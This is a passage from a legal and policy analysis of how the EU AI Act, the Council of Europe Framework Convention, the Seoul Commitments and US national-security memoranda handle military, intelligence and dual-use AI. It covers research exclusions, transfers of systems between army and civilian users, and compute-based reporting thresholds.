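The scoring system would probably have counted as high-impact, so the service would have had to look for the system's 5,000 errors before using it. The framework thus required much of what critics wanted from the Framework Convention. This supports the defenders' claim that states can regulate themselves.

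The framework also states that military uses of AI "shall adhere to the principles and measures" in the Political Declaration. That international pledge was voluntary for states, but the president had now ordered American agencies to follow it.

Outside control was weak, however. The reviewer could be the agency's own chief AI officer. DataGuidance, a regulatory research service, describes an annual inventory of high-impact uses and an AI governance board in each agency. These helped officials see what their own agency was doing. The public could see any categories of banned or high-impact use that an agency added, unless the agency classified them. The framework created no rights enforceable in court, and it left autonomous weapons to the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

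The framework also excluded most basic and applied research, unless its purpose was to develop a particular application within the agency. A government laboratory could probably have trained a powerful general-purpose model as research without following these rules, at least until an agency wanted to use it.

### What remains of them in 2026

A president can rescind a presidential directive at any time. In January 2025, Shaw warned in *The National Security Memo on AI* (2025) that Donald Trump could rescind NSM-25 on his first day in office. Trump did so on 5 June 2026 by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance". That guidance appears to include the framework. Agencies had been due to start following the framework's minimum practices in April 2025, so those practices were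 formally in effect for little more than a year.

NSPM-11 keeps several general duties. Agencies must test the AI they adopt, and it must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They may not use AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable. But the memorandum does not list high-impact uses or require a comparison of benefits and risks. It does not repeat the ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions, and it does not mention international law or the Political Declaration. Its references to privacy concern American citizens, whereas many of the 2024 bans protected "individuals".

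Officials had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write a policy on AI in national security systems, a classified annex and a new version of the directive on autonomous weapons. Standard testing methods were due a month later. The policy was to follow the government's rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules require tests and impact assessments for high-impact AI, so the policy could restore much of what the 2024 framework required. It is unclear how much of this work agencies have finished, and some of it may never become public.

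Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision of the weapons directive shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

Commentators disagree about how much NSPM-11 changed. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC wrote that the memorandum "pays lip service" to rights. By contrast, Klare, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), groups it with an order on AI security as signs of a more cautious approach. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, give separate assessments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Horowitz sees more continuity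 than change but doubts that people will trust this administration to apply the policy responsibly. Nguyen stresses that the memorandum moves testing from a civilian standards body into the security agencies.

Horowitz's view of the general principles is persuasive because both presidents wanted tested systems and accountable commanders. But the specific bans and procedures were the part of the 2024 rules an inspector could have checked, and NSPM-11 removed them before their replacements existed.

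It also weakens one outside check. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The government has good reason for this, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a system in the middle of a battle. But a company that discovered a serious danger in its model could not withdraw it from military use on its own.

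### The five tests

The table applies five tests to each body of law. "Outside" means outside the agency that uses the AI.

| Body of law | Testing before use | Disclosure to anyone outside | Power to stop | Remedy for people harmed | Check during development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency condition | None of its own | None | None | None | None |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Not expressly; proportionality may require it | Yes, to independent supervisors in bulk interception | Yes, an independent body can end unlawful interception | Yes, though it may take years | Only where development affects people's rights, for example by using their data |
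| UN covenant on civil and political rights | Not expressly | States report to a UN committee | The committee cannot give binding orders | National courts; complaints to the committee only where the state allows them | As above, with weaker enforcement |
| Law of armed conflict, including Article 36 | Legal review of new weapons, which may require tests | None required | The state must not use unlawful weapons, but judges this itself | Compensation between states; war-crimes trials in serious cases | Yes, but only for the legality of weapons, means and methods |
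| US framework of 2024 (rescinded) | Yes, for high-impact uses | Limited public lists | Agencies had to reject systems that failed | No enforceable right | Little; most research was excluded |
| US memorandum of 2026 | Yes, with methods to follow | No public disclosure required | Commanders and agency heads; suppliers may not disable systems | No enforceable right | No required check for dangerous abilities |

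Defenders of the exclusions are right that other law already covers many of the worst uses of AI. A state may not use it to attack civilians deliberately, and a European intelligence service may not intercept messages in bulk without independent supervision. A new AI treaty that only repeated these prohibitions would achieve little. National law can also go further than any treaty, as the American framework did for a time.

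Existing law leaves a gap where nobody has yet suffered harm. Outside Europe, an intelligence service may face no international duty to test its software or let an independent body see the results. The gap is largest during development. A defence laboratory might train a general-purpose model and find that it can design dangerous pathogens. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids the state from developing biological weapons, but it does not clearly forbid the model. Article 36 would apply only if the state regarded the model as a means of warfare. No treaty expressly requires the laboratory to test for such abilities, pause the training or warn other governments. A company planning to sell such a model in the EU would have to notify the European Commission once the training passed a set amount of computing power.

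Removing the national security and defence exclusions from the Framework Convention, as the critics asked, would have closed only part of this gap. Intelligence services would have had to assess risks, document their systems and, where appropriate, test them before use. But the separate exclusion for research in Article 3(3) would have remained, so the defence laboratory could still have trained its model without breaking the treaty.

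## Whether state AI can be kept apart from civilian AI

The exclusions in the AI Act and the Framework Convention depend on an AI system's purpose, so they work only if someone can tell one purpose from another. The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes comments on the first draft from Japan, an observer in the treaty talks. Japan called it "questionable" whether anyone can sharply distinguish intended applications during design and development, because AI is generally dual use.

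Japan doubted that a state could tell military AI from civilian AI while a system was still being developed. The purpose of a program is obvious once it is guiding a missile, but engineers training a model that can write, code and read images may not know whether an army, a bank or both will use it. The draft Japan was reading excluded the "design, development and application" of systems used for national defence, so a state would have had to classify a system before knowing who would use it. The final treaty refers to "activities" and "matters" instead, which lets a government classify each use separately, but the government still has to decide how to treat the training.

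The table shows how three of the instruments would treat four situations.

| Situation | AI Act | Framework Convention | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry trains a frontier model for classified use only | Outside: Article 2(3), and Article 2(8) during development | Defence: outside, Article 3(4). Intelligence: the state may leave it out, Article 3(2). Development: mostly outside, Article 3(3) | No promise, because no ministry signed |
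| A company sells one model to the public and to an army | The company has duties; the army's use is outside: Article 2(3), Recital 24 | Public sales: measures chosen by each party, Article 3(1)(b). Army's use: outside, Article 3(4) | The company's promises apply whoever buys the model: paragraphs I to IV |
| An army passes a system to police or border guards | Inside once the new use begins: Recital 24 | Inside, Article 3(1)(a), unless the state invokes national security | No promise by the army or the police |
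| An intelligence agency borrows a civilian system in an emergency | The agency's use is outside: Article 2(3), Recital 24 | The state may leave it out: Article 3(2) | No promise by the agency; a signatory should have assessed foreseeable uses: paragraph I |

### A ministry's own frontier model

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes "AI systems" used exclusively for defence but does not mention AI models. The Act treats the two separately, since a system adds an interface and other parts that let people use the model. Its exclusions for research name both, in the July 2026 text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. Suppose a European defence ministry trains a general-purpose model as capable as the best commercial ones and uses it only in a chatbot on a classified network. Read literally, Article 2(3) excludes the chatbot without mentioning the model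 inside it.

This probably makes no difference to a ministry that trains a model for its own staff and does not sell it, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models arise only when a provider places a model on the market. Article 3(9) and (10) define that as first supplying the model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity".

The rules on in-house use support a counter-argument. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, which includes using it in-house, should count as having placed the model on the market. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, also counts a model as placed on the market if its internal use affects the rights of people in the EU, as an intelligence service's screening of residents surely would.

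Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, finds the argument based on Recital 97 more persuasive than a broad reading of "placing on the market", but still calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. Pistillo is writing about AI companies, and the argument is weaker for a ministry because Article 2(3) excludes the system whose entry into service would have triggered the duties.

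The law is less clear if a contractor trains the model. The European Commission gives copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as an example of placing it on the market, and a firm that delivers a model to the ministry for payment seems to do this. On a literal reading, the firm would have to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models even though the ministry's system was exempt. The wording does not settle the point, but a court would probably extend the exclusion to the model, since the reasons in Recital 24 apply equally to the model and the system.

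### Development work without a security clause

If the EU deleted the national-security exclusion in Article 2(3) of its AI Act, a ministry's training run would still fall outside the Act. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. This covers training a model and checking in a laboratory whether it can help design a pathogen.

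The AI Act's exclusion for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give the example of a town that tests face recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival. The town must follow the Act's rules for such systems or use its special regime for real-world tests. Without the Act's national-security exclusion, a ministry that tested its model on real travellers would have to do the same.

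Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exclusion continues to apply once a model is in use, so a state laboratory could use such a model for years to design new materials. Under Recital 25, the Act still applies to other AI systems that researchers use, such as a general office assistant. The Act does not define scientific research, and a weapons laboratory might well claim that its work counts.

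These exclusions apply to companies too, but a company that plans to sell its model has duties during training. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the current threshold of more than 10^25 computing operations in training. The European Commission notes that a developer can know this before training is complete, because developers plan their computing in advance. A ministry with no plans to sell its model has no such duty. Companies also use models internally before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months, according to Pistillo, but a ministry could use its model internally without ever releasing it.

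The research exclusion in Article 3(3) of the Framework Convention leaves a similar gap. The exclusion does not apply to tests that could interfere with human rights, so it might not cover a laboratory that tested its model on intercepted private messages. It would probably cover a laboratory that trained a model on public text and then measured the model's skill at cyberattacks.

According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a system developed through excluded research must in principle comply with the treaty once it is available, "including in regard to their design and development". A government would then have to review how its staff had built the system. That review could reveal biased training data, but it would come too late to prevent a theft or an accident during training. Parties also have a duty under Article 25(2) to exchange information, "as appropriate", about risks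 that have arisen in research. The research exclusion leaves that duty in place, so it could apply before a system is available.

These exclusions have ordinary reasons, since few governments want to regulate every experiment. The European Commission describes Article 2(8) as consistent with the "market-based logic" of the AI Act. But the exclusions would leave most of a state's development work outside both texts even if neither had a security clause.

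The Seoul Commitments are stronger here because the promises to assess risks (paragraph I) and not to develop a model that is too dangerous (paragraph IV) can apply during training. These promises would suit a ministry's training run well, but no ministry has made them.

### One model for the public and the army

The AI Act's exclusion depends on a system's purpose. Under Recital 24, the provider of a model with both civilian and military customers must comply with the Act, and only the army's own use is excluded. Since a company can't document only the civilian part of a training run, its civilian duties also cover much of the work behind the army's model.

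The rule is less effective when a company makes a separate version for the armed forces. Vogiatzoglou, writing on Verfassungsblog, expected suppliers serving both markets to need at least two types of system, one that complied with the Act and one that did not. She also suggested that systems made solely for national security might not be profitable. That is plausible for products built from scratch, but a company can adapt a general-purpose model for a small fraction of what it cost to train. It can make a copy that refuses fewer requests, supply it only to the armed forces and leave the public version unchanged. The exclusion would then apply to the system built on that copy.

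Companies already make separate versions of their AI models for national-security work. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national-security customers. Anthropic said these models refused less often when working with classified material.

The Framework Convention is less clear about shared models. Its explanatory report comments on dual-use systems only for the opt-out in Article 3(2), not for the defence exclusion in Article 3(4). Article 3(4) also does not contain the word "exclusively". A government could therefore argue that a model trained partly for its army is, as a whole, a matter "relating to national defence".

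### An army's system in police hands

If an army develops software that recognises faces in drone footage and later gives it to border guards, the software then falls under the EU's AI Act, according to Recital 24. The same applies to an army drone lent for a flood rescue. The European Commission's guidelines add that the border guards' agency must verify that the software complies with the Act before using it. They also treat all law enforcement as covered, as well as the work of Europol and the EU border agency Frontex.

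The agency might be unable to verify much. Constantino and van der Linden think a repurposed military system would probably count as high-risk and so need a CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. They ask whether anything guarantees this. The 2026 amendments have also postponed most of the high-risk duties until December 2027. Until then, the main protection is the Act's list of banned practices, which includes real-time face recognition by police in public places, with narrow exceptions.

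Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, interviewed several specialists about such transfers. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi argued that checks at this stage come too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected data and trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are "de facto mandatory".

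If a border agency adopts software developed for the army, military certification could provide good evidence that the software is reliable and secure. But a test of how well it finds enemy soldiers would not show whether its use at the border leads to travellers of one ethnic group being stopped too often. The agency could test for that itself, but it could not find out whether the army had gathered the training images lawfully unless the army opened its files, which may be classified.

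Recital 24 of the Act gives rules both for systems with mixed purposes and for systems that change purpose. Another of Besliu's interviewees, the political scientist Justinas Lingevičius, therefore went too far in saying that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. The weakness of these rules is that the body responsible for compliance may lack the information it needs to apply them.

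The Framework Convention covers ordinary policing but has no specific rule for systems transferred from one user to another. Article 16 provides for testing, where appropriate, before a system is available for first use and when someone significantly modifies it. Software that an army has used for years and passes on unchanged doesn't clearly meet either condition. The duty to consider a system's context and intended use would still be a good reason to assess it again. A government that wanted the software for border control could avoid the question of reassessment by claiming that this use protects its national security.

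### A civilian system in an emergency

If an intelligence agency takes over a railway company's camera software to look for suspects after a bombing, Recital 24 puts this use outside the AI Act. The European Commission treats a private operator working for the agency the same way. The railway's staff could therefore search for faces in real time on the agency's behalf, whereas the police would normally need prior authorisation for the same search.

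The Act is thus stricter about systems that leave the security field than about those that enter it. It requires the border guards to check the army's software before using it, but requires no check or public notice when the intelligence agency takes over the railway's software. It also sets no date for returning the software, so the agency could keep using it throughout the investigation, even if that lasted two years.

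The national-security exclusion still has limits. The Court of Justice's definition of national security would cover a bombing but not cable theft, and the European Commission notes that the Court has also ruled out road safety and the administration of justice. Vogiatzoglou points out that EU data-protection law may also apply, because a private company originally collected the footage.

When the agency returns the software, the Act applies to it again. If the agency has retrained it, the railway may be running a system that works differently without knowing what has changed. The Act has rules for substantial modifications, but the railway can follow them only if the agency tells it about the changes.

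Under the Framework Convention, the state could rely on Article 3(2) to exclude the agency's use, again without announcing it. The Seoul Commitments would matter only if the software contained a signatory's frontier model. In that case, the developer should have considered foreseeable uses before release, but the agency would have made no commitment.

### Commercial models in defence and intelligence work

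Armed forces now commonly use models from companies that also serve the public. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gave its staff a government version of Google's Gemini. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement for access to Mistral AI's models. All five companies had signed the Seoul Commitments, so their promises extend to these models.

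Suppliers can also set their own limits. Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Besliu reports that the company resisted pressure to remove the safeguards. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement for classified work and said the agreement included similar limits.

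Both sides in this dispute could tell the contested uses from the others, but they disagreed about who should decide whether to allow them. The government reasonably argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, should determine how an army may fight. But without binding public rules, the supplier's terms were one of the few outside limits on what the military did with the model. Such terms are also easy to change. In February 2025, for example, Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

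### Defence-funded AI in Europe

There is less evidence of AI moving in the other direction, from military projects into civilian life. Besliu looked at two projects funded by the European Defence Fund, through which the EU supports military research and development. FaRADAI (€18 million) involves the German company HENSOLDT, which develops AI for military settings where data are scarce. EU-GUARDIAN (€13.5 million) is led by the Spanish company Indra and automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks.

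Both companies also develop dual-use AI. Indra offers IndraMind for critical defence operations and modernising civil infrastructure. HENSOLDT makes computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft. It told Besliu that neither the computers nor the sensors had gone into civilian use.

Besliu reports no confirmed case of AI from either project passing into civilian use, so the examples show only that it could happen. But the lack of confirmed cases is not very reassuring, because no single EU institution has the authority to track these systems after a project ends. A Commission spokesperson said the fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that".

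### Export control and public procurement

Defenders of the exclusions can reply that other laws routinely separate military from civilian goods. Export controls do so partly by technical features. EU rules, for example, exempt some thermal cameras from the strictest controls if they record no more than nine frames a second, which makes them less useful for aiming weapons. Officials can also ask who the buyer is and what the goods are for, and refuse a licence if either answer worries them.

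Public procurement law separates military from civilian purchases more directly by their purpose, and courts have enforced the distinction. Italy bought helicopters for its police, fire brigade and forestry service without competitive tenders, arguing that they might also have military uses. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled that a merely possible military use did not justify skipping the tenders.

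These examples show that a test based on purpose can work for finished products. The railway's cameras and the army's face-recognition software are similar enough to helicopters that a court could judge what an agency was using them for. In export control and procurement, someone other than the user can check the claimed purpose. An exporter has to convince a licensing office, and a rival manufacturer can complain about a missing tender. But a ministry that builds its own AI can decide for itself that the system is for defence, and neither the AI Act nor the treaty requires it to tell anyone.

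General-purpose models are harder to classify because the same model can draft a letter or plan a cyberattack. They have no technical feature that helps separate civilian from military products, as frame rate does for cameras. A test of whether engineers designed the product specifically for military use would miss most of these models, since they are valued for doing many things. A buyer's stated purpose is also less informative than it is for a helicopter, because an analyst can switch from a civilian task to a military one by typing a new request.

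A ministry can log everything its staff ask a model to do, even on a classified network, and an inspector with security clearance could check a sample. This makes it feasible to separate military from civilian uses of general-purpose models, provided that someone outside the ministry sees the logs.

Japan's doubt is justified for training, where logs cannot help. Rules for that stage could depend on the model's abilities or the computing power used to train it. The United States tried this in January 2025 with an export rule covering the most advanced closed models above a set amount of training computation, whether military or civilian. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it. The AI Act also sets a computing threshold, at 10^25 operations, but applies it only to models that reach the market.

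A government could apply such a threshold to its own laboratories without deciding whether a model was military. If a defence ministry objected that reporting a large training run would reveal its plans, it could report to a small, security-cleared body rather than have the whole run exempted from the rules.
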